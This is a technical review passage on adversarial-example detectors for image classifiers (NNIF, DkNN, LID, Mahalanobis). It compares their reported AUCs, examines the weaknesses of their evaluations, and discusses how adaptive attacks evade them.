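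Cohen and colleagues compared NNIF with three other methods. The deep k-nearest-neighbours method (DkNN) checks the labels of an input's neighbours, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input lies from the nearest class average. DkNN's inventors had not turned it into a detector, so Cohen and colleagues did so for the comparison.

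Two features of the test design make detection easier than it would be in use. First, Cohen and colleagues removed the images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, which were 792 of the 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 and 3,201 on CIFAR-100. A real system would receive those images too. They plot some of the removed images separately in their histograms but give no false-positive rate for them.

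Some of the attacks were weak. PGD changed only 47.73% of the labels on SVHN and EAD only 48.14% on CIFAR-10, although neither had a defence to overcome. CW changed between 94% and 99%, depending on the dataset.

### Results on known attacks

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, using validation images altered by that attack. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of NNIF and of whichever rival did best. NNIF, LID and the Mahalanobis detector used every layer of the network, while DkNN used only the embedding, which gave it better results.

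| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 99.96 | 99.50 | 99.32 | 99.50 | 98.31 | 95.09 |
| | Best rival | 99.80 | 99.56 | 97.49 | 97.82 | 94.74 | 89.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 99.96 | 97.50 | 77.17 | 96.51 | 96.60 | 74.86 |
| | Best rival | 99.87 | 96.44 | 76.71 | 93.77 | 78.53 | 78.42 |
| SVHN | NNIF | 100.00 | 99.76 | 99.06 | 99.59 | 96.18 | 97.40 |
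| | Best rival | 100.00 | 99.91 | 97.92 | 99.18 | 94.47 | 95.77 |

NNIF came first in 14 of the 18 comparisons and tied in one. The best rival was usually the Mahalanobis detector, including against PGD on CIFAR-10, where it reached 94.74. The largest gap, 18 points, was for PGD on CIFAR-100.

The detector is weakest against DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-100. An AUC of 77.17 means that in nearly a quarter of random pairs, the detector rates the natural image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. A likely reason is the classifier's poor test accuracy on this dataset, 68%. Many natural images probably lie close to a boundary between classes, where DeepFool also leaves the images it alters.

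The paper shows ROC curves only for DeepFool and CW on CIFAR-10, and gives no true-positive rate at 1% false positives. On CIFAR-10, NNIF with the embedding alone had an AUC of 99.82 against DeepFool but an accuracy of 97.86%. If the error rate were the same for natural and adversarial images, the detector would reject about 2% of natural inputs, or about 21,000 in a million.

These figures also depend heavily on details of the set-up. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared its own detector with NNIF and its rivals, using the same type of network and the same datasets. When Wang's group reran the rivals on CIFAR-10, DkNN's AUC against DeepFool was 76.91, while Cohen and colleagues had reported 95.82. LID's AUC was lower against PGD (72.91 instead of 93.24) but higher against EAD (94.06 instead of 83.46). Part of the difference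 for DkNN may come from tuning, since Wang's group compared each input with 100 neighbours and Cohen's with 4,900.

Wang and colleagues kept NNIF's original settings, unlike those of the other detectors, because retraining it would have taken too long. They also left its entries for AutoAttack, a newer suite of attacks, blank. Fourteen of the NNIF figures in their table match the original ones to the second decimal place. The other detectors' figures changed so much that Wang and colleagues almost certainly copied these fourteen, so the table does not independently confirm the original results.

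According to Wang and colleagues, the NNIF result for FGSM used a perturbation budget of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the common 8/255, and larger changes are usually easier to detect. When they cut the FGSM budget to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUC of DkNN fell from 80.35 to 68.17 and that of LID from 99.99 to 97.51. They give no NNIF figure for the smaller budget.

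### Which features do the work

To see which of NNIF's four groups of features mattered, Cohen and colleagues trained detectors on every combination of them, using CIFAR-10 and the embedding alone. These are some of the resulting AUCs:

| Features | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 84.19 | 97.41 | 99.79 | 97.27 |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.85 | 85.27 | 98.27 | 81.91 |
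| Distances to harmful examples | 78.99 | 83.23 | 82.11 | 89.97 |
| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.40 | 51.93 | 66.14 | 53.14 |
| All four groups | 87.75 | 97.67 | 99.82 | 99.05 |

Distances to the helpful examples account for nearly all of the detector's performance. Against DeepFool, they score 99.79 on their own, compared with 99.82 for the full detector, and adding the ranks of the same examples changes nothing. The ranks of the harmful examples are almost useless except against DeepFool. Cohen and colleagues explain that harmful examples usually belong to a class other than the predicted one, so they rank far down the list of nearest neighbours whether or not the input is adversarial.

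This casts some doubt on the hypothesis behind NNIF, because ranks directly measure whether helpful examples and nearest neighbours coincide. Distance to the helpful examples could be large simply because the input lies far from all the training images of the predicted class. A detector could measure that without influence functions.

The obvious control would be to replace the helpful examples with the nearest training images of the predicted class and train the same regression on their distances. Cohen and colleagues report no such test. This control would need no gradients or Hessian, so if it reached a similar AUC, the method's compute-heavy influence calculation would be unnecessary. In the toy example from the previous section, both versions select the same images. The two cats nearest the clean image are A and B, and the two dogs nearest the altered image are D and F. We also took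 these pairs to be the most helpful examples.

With the embedding alone, NNIF beat all three rival detectors against DeepFool and CW on CIFAR-10. But none of the rivals uses distances to individual examples of the predicted class, and they all give the regression far fewer inputs, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

Ranks can matter, though, at least on a dataset with many classes. In the experiment with an adaptive attacker, described below, Cohen and colleagues also tested NNIF against the ordinary CW attack on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 85.42% with the ranks and distances of the helpful examples, and 74.09% with the distances alone. Perhaps distances on CIFAR-100 vary too much between classes for a single rule to work, and ranks correct for that. But a detector could also compute ranks for nearest neighbours of the predicted class, so this result doesn't show that influence functions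 are needed either.

Based on the ablation, Cohen and colleagues suggest deploying a detector that only applies a threshold to the distances to the helpful examples, because an attacker might obtain the parameters of the regression. This detector would be easier to run, but it is hard to see how it would be safer. The threshold is also a parameter that an attacker might obtain, and distances are easier to attack than ranks.

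### Attacks missing from the training data

Cohen and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM images only and ran them on the other five attacks. The results for NNIF on CIFAR-10 depend strongly on whether the detector uses all layers or only the embedding:

| Attack | All layers, trained on the same attack | All layers, trained on FGSM | Embedding, trained on the same attack | Embedding, trained on FGSM |
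|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.96 | 99.96 | 87.75 | 87.75 |
| JSMA | 99.50 | 92.76 | 97.67 | 94.81 |
| DeepFool | 99.32 | 79.84 | 99.82 | 97.98 |
| CW | 99.50 | 84.44 | 99.05 | 98.98 |
| PGD | 98.31 | 81.66 | 94.01 | 93.94 |
| EAD | 95.09 | 70.02 | 88.06 | 86.95 |

When the detector uses all layers, its AUC falls by 15 to 25 points on every unseen attack except JSMA, but it barely changes when the detector uses only the embedding. The pattern is the same on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the embedding transfers better to DeepFool, CW and EAD, while using all layers works better on JSMA and PGD.

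The FGSM row suggests why. Using all layers instead of only the embedding raises the AUC from 87.75 to 99.96, so the earlier layers must contain a strong trace of this attack. FGSM shifts almost every pixel by the full perturbation budget, which adds a texture that early layers are well suited to detecting. A regression trained on FGSM images presumably learns to rely on that texture, which the other attacks don't produce.

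Some of the loss may be overfitting. The all-layer detector uses all the embedding detector's features and many more, so with enough data it should do at least as well. But against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, it scored 77.17 even when trained on DeepFool images, while the embedding detector scored 84.20. The regression was trained on at most 1,416 images in that case, because the classifier labelled only 708 of the 1,000 validation images correctly.

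A defender therefore has to choose between using all layers and using the embedding. The best figures in the first table come from detectors that use all layers and were trained on the attack they are tested against. Against unknown attacks, a detector would do better with the embedding, but then the AUC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 is 87.75, the lowest of the four methods. The experiment is also limited to one direction, because Cohen and colleagues did not train on a stronger attack, such as PGD, and test on the rest.

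### The cost of each decision

Comparing the 9,208 usable CIFAR-10 test images, and six adversarial versions of each, with all 49,000 training examples would require about 3.2 billion influence scores. Cohen and colleagues use a sample of 10,000 training examples, which reduces this to about 640 million. They consider the sample good enough for their results but do not report how the AUC changes with its size, so it is unclear whether the full training set would help or how much smaller the sample could be.

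Storing the gradients in advance would not easily solve the problem, because they would take up roughly four terabytes at ordinary precision. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, and each of the 49,000 training examples has a gradient with one number per weight. The detector also has to keep the training set's embeddings in memory. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector that uses fewer resources, describes this kind of storage as a significant burden for every method that compares inputs with a reference set, and says the burden grows with the size of the set.

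Other researchers treat the amount of computation NNIF needs as its main drawback. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, 2021) criticise it for computing influence over the entire training set while the system is running, and leave it out of the four detectors they compare with their own. Wang and colleagues report that their detector needs less than 5 milliseconds per image on an older graphics card.

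*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) lists several faster ways of estimating influence, including TracIn, which uses gradients saved at checkpoints during training, and a factored approximation of the Hessian that works even for large language models. Either might make NNIF fast enough to be practical, but the detector would need testing again with the new scores.

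FastIF, another method on the list, would be a poor fit for NNIF. To save time, it computes influence only for the training examples nearest to the input, but NNIF identifies adversarial inputs by checking whether the most helpful training examples are far from the input. If only the 100 nearest examples are candidates, no helpful example can rank below 100th in nearness, whether the input is natural or adversarial, so the shortcut would remove much of the difference that NNIF measures.

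### The adaptive test

Cohen and colleagues ran one experiment with an attacker who knows about NNIF. They call it "white-box", but the attacker has only limited knowledge: the classifier, the full training set and the design of the detector, without its parameters. The attack adds a term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\Big(\ell(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\|h(x')-h(z_i)\|_1\Big).$$

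Here $h$ gives the embedding of an image, $\ell$ is the usual term that rewards a wrong label, and $z_1,\dots,z_M$ are the training examples most helpful to the *original* image. Cohen and colleagues took the form of this objective from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an earlier kernel-density detector. They used 50 helpful examples for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 5 for CIFAR-100, and defended with a version of NNIF based only on the ranks and distances of helpful examples in the embedding.

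| Dataset | Attack | Attacks that fail with no detector (%) | NNIF accuracy (%) | NNIF accuracy, distances only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary CW | 5.54 | 91.95 | 91.96 |
| | Adaptive | 13.69 | 90.81 | 90.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary CW | 1.10 | 85.42 | 74.09 |
| | Adaptive | 0.90 | 91.15 | 65.48 |
| SVHN | Ordinary CW | 4.31 | 94.65 | 94.65 |
| | Adaptive | 54.04 | 75.21 | 75.27 |

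Cohen and colleagues conclude that NNIF is robust. On CIFAR-10 it lost only about one point under the adaptive attack. On SVHN it lost almost 20, which they attribute to the attack's low success rate. They argue that if the attack changes the label of fewer than half of the images, the detector faces only the hardest cases. On CIFAR-100 the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one. They explain that the attack targets distances, while the detector also uses ranks, which they say are hard to attack. As proof that the attack works as intended, they point to the fall from 74.09% to 65.48% when the detector uses distances alone.

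The main problem is that the new term pulls the embedding towards the wrong examples. Suppose the attacker wants a cat labelled as a dog. The examples most helpful to the original image are cats, so the new term pulls the embedding towards cats while $\ell$ pulls it towards dogs. If the label does change, the detector computes influence for the label "dog" and measures distances to the helpful dogs, so the attack has optimised distances that the detector no longer uses.

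In the toy example, the altered cat at (2.5, 2.7) has a mean distance of 3.38 from A and B, the cats that were helpful to the original, and the detector rejects it with a probability of 97%. If the attacker could move it to (4, 4), its mean distance from the two cats would rise to 5.33, which the new term would penalise. But its mean distance from the dogs D and F would fall from 3.77 to 1.83, the probability would drop to 41%, and the detector would accept it.

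Cohen and colleagues write that in theory the attack should constrain the neighbours of the altered image, but that they did not do this because one cannot differentiate through a nearest-neighbour search. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by keeping a list of target images fixed for a few steps at a time.

The constant $c$ makes the conflict worse. The ordinary attack raises $c$ until the label changes. Here $c$ multiplies both terms, so raising it strengthens the pull towards the cats as much as the pull towards the dogs. With 50 examples in the sum, the pull towards the cats can easily be the stronger of the two. This would explain why the attack failed on 54.04% of SVHN images even with no detector in place. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can alter an image, so a working version should be able to change nearly every label. On CIFAR-100,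 where the sum had only five examples, the failure rate did not rise.

The conflict does not explain every result. A pull in the wrong direction should make altered images easier to detect, which fits the rise on CIFAR-100 but not the fall there when the detector used distances alone. It is also unclear whether Cohen and colleagues trained the regression on images from the adaptive attack, though they do report the attack's success rate on the validation images, which they use for training. If they did, the detector was trained on an attack that was meant to be new to it.

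Even taken at face value, the SVHN result suggests that the adaptive attack roughly doubles the attacker's success rate, despite being badly built. This assumes that the detector is equally accurate on natural and adversarial images. The ordinary attack changes 95.69% of labels and the detector misses about 5% of the altered images, so roughly 5% of all attempts get past both the classifier and the detector. The adaptive attack changes only 45.96% of labels, but the detector misses about 25% of the altered images, so roughly 11% of attempts succeed. The detector may miss more images under the adaptive attack because only hard cases remain, but an attacker can keep those cases and discard the rest.

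This attack was badly aimed, so its failure is not evidence of robustness. A better attack would pull the embedding towards training images of a wrong class, as the previous section suggested, and give this pull its own weight. This would serve both goals, since moving the embedding into the middle of the dog images also makes the label "dog" more secure. The attacker could check progress against a substitute detector trained the same way. An even simpler first test would be to raise $\kappa$, the Carlini-Wagner setting that makes the network more confident in its error. Wang and colleagues, who modelled their experiments on those of Cohen and colleagues, list a value of only 0.8, at which the attack stops soon after the image crosses the boundary.

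There is some reason to expect that such an attack would defeat NNIF within a small budget, though this would have to be tested. Abusnaina and colleagues plotted the embeddings of CIFAR-10 images after a Carlini-Wagner attack in their own white-box setting. The adversarial and natural images overlapped considerably, far more than for the ordinary attack. However, a two-dimensional plot is only a rough guide to distances, and they used a different network.

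### Tests by other groups

One other group, Tonni and Dras (2023), rebuilt NNIF and adapted it to text in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*. Their classifier was BERT, a language model, with extra layers trained for two tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of the two attacks made small spelling changes, such as "appr0priate" for "appropriate", and the other swapped words for near-synonyms, such as "trips" for "visits".

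Tonni and Dras report that NNIF did better than several strong recent detectors for text. This makes it less likely that the original results were an accident of one code base or one kind of image. It is little evidence of security, because both attacks aim only to fool the classifier, not the detector. Tonni and Dras also used only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, a weakness shared with the original test.

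A search of arXiv and the web found no independent adaptive attack on NNIF, though one may exist. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, note that adaptive attacks are hard to design and that, according to recent work, most detectors have been incompletely evaluated as a result. They propose a generic attack to address this. The amount of computation NNIF needs may be a further obstacle, since checking whether an attack has worked requires computing thousands of influence scores for each image.

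## Detectors based on neighbours and distances in the network's features

Cohen and colleagues compared NNIF with deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the Mahalanobis detector. These three detectors use only the classifier's activations, not influence scores. They need far less computation than NNIF because they don't require the gradients of 49,000 training examples. Other researchers have attacked DkNN and LID directly, and their results also matter for NNIF because it depends on the same kind of neighbour search.

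### Counting neighbours at every layer

A deep network produces a new set of activations at each layer. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a panda so that the network labels it a school bus. The pixels have hardly changed, so the image starts out close to other pandas, and some layer must move it towards the buses. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses this argument to justify checking the neighbours at every layer, not only in the embedding. The method has four steps.

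1. Run the input through the network. At each layer $\lambda$, find the $k$ training images with the most similar activations, and collect their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. Papernot and McDaniel used $k=75$ and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
2. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label: $\alpha(x,j)=\sum_\lambda |\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}|$.
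3. Make the same count for a calibration set of images held out from training, using their true labels. The p-value $p_j(x)$ is the share of calibration images whose count is at least $\alpha(x,j)$.
4. Output the label with the highest p-value. This p-value is the credibility of the answer, and a low credibility marks the input as suspicious.

With four layers, an input has 300 neighbours. Suppose 12 of the neighbours of a clean cat image are not cats, and 300 of 750 calibration images have at least 12 neighbours that disagree with their label. The label "cat" then has a p-value of 300/750, or 0.40. If even the best label for an altered image disagrees with 140 neighbours, and only three calibration images have a count that high, the image's credibility is 3/750, or 0.004.

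The calibration step lets a defender choose the false-positive rate in advance. If natural inputs resemble the calibration images, about 10% of them will have a p-value below 0.1 for their true label, so rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 rejects at most about 10% of natural inputs. But with 750 calibration images, the defender can only set the rate in steps of about one in 750, which is too coarse where attacks are very rare.

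DkNN scores the network's label and also replaces it with its own. Replacing the label changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 percentage points. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Papernot and McDaniel measured on adversarial images before rejecting any. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to projected gradient descent, and GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

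| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network alone | 27.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | DkNN | 54.9 | 16.8 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | Network alone | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| | DkNN | 28.6 | 17.9 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | Network alone | 12.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| | DkNN | 22.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack does at least as well as the other two against the undefended network, yet DkNN recovers the correct label for most of its images. The attack ran with $\kappa=0$, so it stopped as soon as an image crossed the decision boundary, where many neighbours still have the correct label. BIM runs for a fixed number of steps, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect that its images take on some characteristics of the wrong class. That fits the prediction that NNIF will also have trouble detecting images well past the boundary.

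Papernot and McDaniel rely on credibility to catch the images that DkNN mislabels. On the traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 can also reject up to about half of all clean images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, found that this threshold rejected 47.54% of clean images.

### Attacks on the neighbour vote

Like NNIF's ranks, a neighbour vote changes only in jumps and gives an attacker no gradient to follow.

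Papernot and McDaniel tested an adaptive attack that targets the network's first-layer activations instead of the neighbours' vote. For each input, the attacker picks a guide, the image from another class with the most similar first-layer activations. The attacker then changes the input, within the budget, to bring its first-layer activations as close as possible to the guide's. If they match, the later layers' activations and the neighbours should match too. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel did not count this as a clear defeat, because the successful images were either ambiguous or so altered that a person could see the wrong digit in them.

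Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that this attack demands more than it needs to. To win the vote, an attacker needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, not an exact match with one image. They replaced the vote with a smooth function:

$$\min_\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(z+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-au}}.$$

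Here $z$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the change to it, $f_\lambda$ the activations at layer $\lambda$, and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ a fixed set of training images. The weight $w_i$ is +1 for images of the wrong class and −1 for images of the original class, but the attack on DkNN used only images of the wrong class. The threshold $\eta_\lambda$ estimates how close a training image must be to count among the $k$ nearest. It is fixed at the average distance between a training image and its $k$-th neighbour, so the attack doesn't have to search for neighbours while it runs.

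In a real vote, a training image counts fully if it lies within the threshold and not at all if it lies outside. The sigmoid makes this change gradual, and Sitawarin and Wagner set its steepness $a$ to 4. If the threshold is 0.5, a training image at a distance of 0.6 then affects how the attack changes the input about nine times as strongly as one at 1.4. The attack therefore depends mostly on images that are close to becoming neighbours.

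They tested the attack on MNIST, giving the attacker full knowledge of the network, the training set and the calibration images. In the table, "First layer" is Papernot and McDaniel's attack, and the last two columns are averages over successful adversarial images.

| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy (%) | $L_2$ change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $L_\infty$ of 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
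| Smooth vote | $L_\infty$ of 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First layer | $L_2$ of about 3.5 | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote | $L_2$ of about 3.5 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| First layer | Small $L_2$ preferred | 16.02 | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Smooth vote | Small $L_2$ preferred | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.05 |

With the smooth vote, the attack succeeds on far more images at the same budget, and its $L_2$ version also needs smaller changes. One of their examples suggests why. They turned a six into a five, and almost all of its neighbours in the last layer were fives, but those in the first layer were still mostly sixes. Papernot and McDaniel's attack targets only the first layer, although an attack can succeed without changing most of the neighbours there.

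Whether a person would notice the change depends on the norm. The $L_2$ attacks often altered the digit itself, for example by thinning the stroke that distinguishes a six from a five, or by closing the top of a four so that it resembled a nine. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, the attack spread the change over the whole image and left the digit readable. So DkNN doesn't always force an attacker to make the visible changes that Papernot and McDaniel reported. But a limit of 0.2 is large, more than six times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. Sitawarin and Wagner also give no comparable figure for the undefended network, so their results don't show how much DkNN raises the size of the change an attacker needs.

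The credibility scores still offered some protection. A threshold of 0.1 let through 28% of the adversarial images made with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2. Since the attack fooled DkNN on about 83% of images, roughly 23% of attempts both fooled DkNN and passed the threshold. At a budget of 0.3, DkNN's accuracy fell to zero and 43% of the images passed. The same threshold cut accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, within the loss that the calibration rule allows. These figures overstate the protection, because the attack did not try to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner expect that simple tuning, such as targeting more training images, would help the attacker.

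They also attacked an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels. Under the $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.2, its accuracy was 85.14%, while DkNN's fell to 17.44%. The attack on the pixel classifier may simply be weaker, but the gap suggests that DkNN's weakness comes more from the network's features than from the neighbours' vote. The network's layers can amplify a small change in pixels into a large move in feature space, even though the image barely moves in pixel space.

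### Learning a stand-in for the vote

Li and colleagues attached a single fully connected layer to one of the classifier's layers and trained it to predict how many of an input's neighbours have each label. This layer stands in for the neighbours' vote and has ordinary gradients, so an attacker can run FGSM or BIM through it. Li and colleagues explain that they trained it on the shares of all the labels because training on the winning label alone would make it behave like the original classifier.

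With the budgets from the DkNN paper, BIM through the stand-in cut DkNN's accuracy to 5.97% on MNIST and 10.23% on SVHN. Li and colleagues report an average $L_2$ change of 1.49 on MNIST, less than half that of Sitawarin and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack. When they allowed larger changes, with an average $L_2$ size of 3.0, the adversarial images had an average credibility of 0.46. Clean images averaged 0.66 in Sitawarin and Wagner's test, so a threshold can no longer separate the two groups well.

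It is harder to say how much of this is due to the stand-in. Li and colleagues list DkNN's accuracy under ordinary BIM as 16.80% on MNIST and 17.90% on SVHN. They probably copied these numbers from Papernot and McDaniel's paper, which reports the same figures, so part of the difference may come from using another implementation. Ordinary BIM, which uses no knowledge of DkNN, had already caused most of the loss in accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images that Papernot and McDaniel did not use, the stand-in lowered the accuracy only from 16.28% to 12.88%. Against a plain neighbour vote in one layer of the same network, BIM was more effective without the stand-in, leaving an accuracy of 5.82% compared with 7.54%.

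### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID uses the distances to an input's neighbours and ignores their labels. If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them takes in four times as many points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension $m$ of the region, since the volume of a ball grows as $r^m$. For an input with neighbours at distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$, the estimate is

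$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693 and 0, their mean is −0.693, and the LID is 1.44. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, the mean is −0.140 and the LID is 7.12. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second case the other two are almost as far away, as happens in a space of many dimensions. Only the ratios of the distances matter, so neighbours at 30, 35 and 40 also give an LID of 7.12.

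Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, expected adversarial images to have a high LID. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, so they lie close to a surface of low dimension. An attacker can change every pixel independently, which almost certainly pushes an image off that surface. Its neighbours then tend to come from several classes, which together fill more dimensions than any one class does.

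Their detector computes the LID at every layer of the network and feeds the results to a logistic regression. To save time, it finds the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours within a random batch of only 100 training images. Ma and colleagues trained the regression on clean, adversarial and randomly noisy images, labelling the noisy ones as non-adversarial. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUC was 99.24 on MNIST, 98.94 on CIFAR-10 and 97.60 on SVHN. It was lower against FGSM on CIFAR-10, at 82.38. Ma and colleagues ran all of the attacks with default settings and write that they did not search for the strongest version.

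Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID of one layer to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images against a detector that used LID at that layer alone, and it failed every time against the full detector. They concluded that including LID in the objective did not make detection harder.

### How attackers got past LID

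In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) interpreted the same failure rates as a sign that the attack was broken, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on how much it can change an image. They traced the problem to the neighbour search. The gradient of the LID formula accounts only for the current neighbours. As the image changes, other training images become its nearest neighbours, and a direction that lowered the LID for the old neighbours may not lower it for the new ones. When they tried this objective themselves, the resulting images either kept the right label or triggered the detector.

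They ignored the detector and raised $\kappa$ to make the network more confident in its error, instead of repairing the gradient. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, about half the usual one for CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. LID rejected about 3% of the adversarial images and 2% of the unmodified ones, which is hardly better than rejecting inputs at random.

This attacker has zero knowledge. Athalye and colleagues used two detectors, one trained by Ma and colleagues and one they trained themselves on FGSM. The result also casts doubt on the explanation for LID. If every adversarial image lay between the surfaces of several classes, more confident ones should also have a high LID. An image just past the boundary probably has neighbours from several classes, while one further past it has neighbours from a single class. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID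 is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 adversarial images with different confidence levels, and reported limits to what it can detect. They found LID ineffective against adversarial images made on another network and transferred, so an attacker may be able to get past it without knowing the weights of the classifier or the detector.

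Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. Their paper leaves detection at different confidence levels to future work.

### Distance to the nearest class mean

The Mahalanobis detector needs no neighbour search, because it summarises each class by its average. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud around a mean $\mu_c$, and that all the clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They estimate both from the training images. The score of an input with embedding $f(x)$ is

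$$M(x)=\max_c\,-(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

A low score means the input is far from every class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to how much natural images vary in each direction. Suppose a class has a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along the other. Two inputs each lie 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, one along each axis. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the first is typical and the second very unusual.

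The full detector computes a score at several layers and weights the scores using logistic regression. Before scoring, it moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the score, because this tends to separate natural inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. The table shows Lee and colleagues' AUCs, in percent, for CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer ResNet.

| Detector | Trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
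|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | The same attack | 99.69 | 96.28 | 88.51 | 82.23 |
| | FGSM only | 99.69 | 95.38 | 71.86 | 77.53 |
| Mahalanobis | The same attack | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 |
| | FGSM only | 99.94 | 98.91 | 78.06 | 93.90 |

The paper's introduction describes the 95.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack as the share of adversarial images detected when the detector accepts 95% of natural ones, but the results table gives it as an AUC. These figures also depend a lot on the set-up. LID's AUC against the same attack on CIFAR-10 was 98.94 in Ma and colleagues' test and 82.23 in this one, which used a different network.

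The detector can also recognise kinds of images the network never saw in training. Lee and colleagues fed SVHN images of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier and set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The detector rejected 96.42% of the house numbers, while a threshold on the network's own confidence rejected 32.47%. But nobody chose the house numbers to evade the detector, so this result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who chooses images for that purpose.

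All four attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests target only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would have an easier starting point than with DkNN or LID, because the Mahalanobis distance to a given class mean is a smooth function of the embedding. The detector already computes the necessary gradient when it nudges an input towards a higher score. An attacker could take many such steps towards the mean of a wrong class, say dogs. This should fool both the detector and the classifier. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the network's own labels, so the network will probably label an image near the dog mean "dog". Using several layers gives the attacker more distances to reduce, and the early layers may be hard to fool, as they were in Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on DkNN. Experiments would be needed to find out how much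 the image would have to change.

### Why a missing gradient gives little protection

Athalye and colleagues give a general method for attacking defences that contain a step with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence, but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. The approximate gradient usually still points in a useful direction, but it is slightly wrong each time, so the attack needs more iterations. They tested the method on a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The attack using the approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

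They found that the smooth function works much better when it replaces the step only in the gradient. Using it to compute the output as well was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Both attacks on DkNN use a smooth substitute throughout their search. Sitawarin and Wagner checked the real DkNN only three times in 400 steps and say they did minimal tuning, so a more careful attack could probably do better.

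Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients and not removing adversarial examples:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model beats one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient methods do not.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

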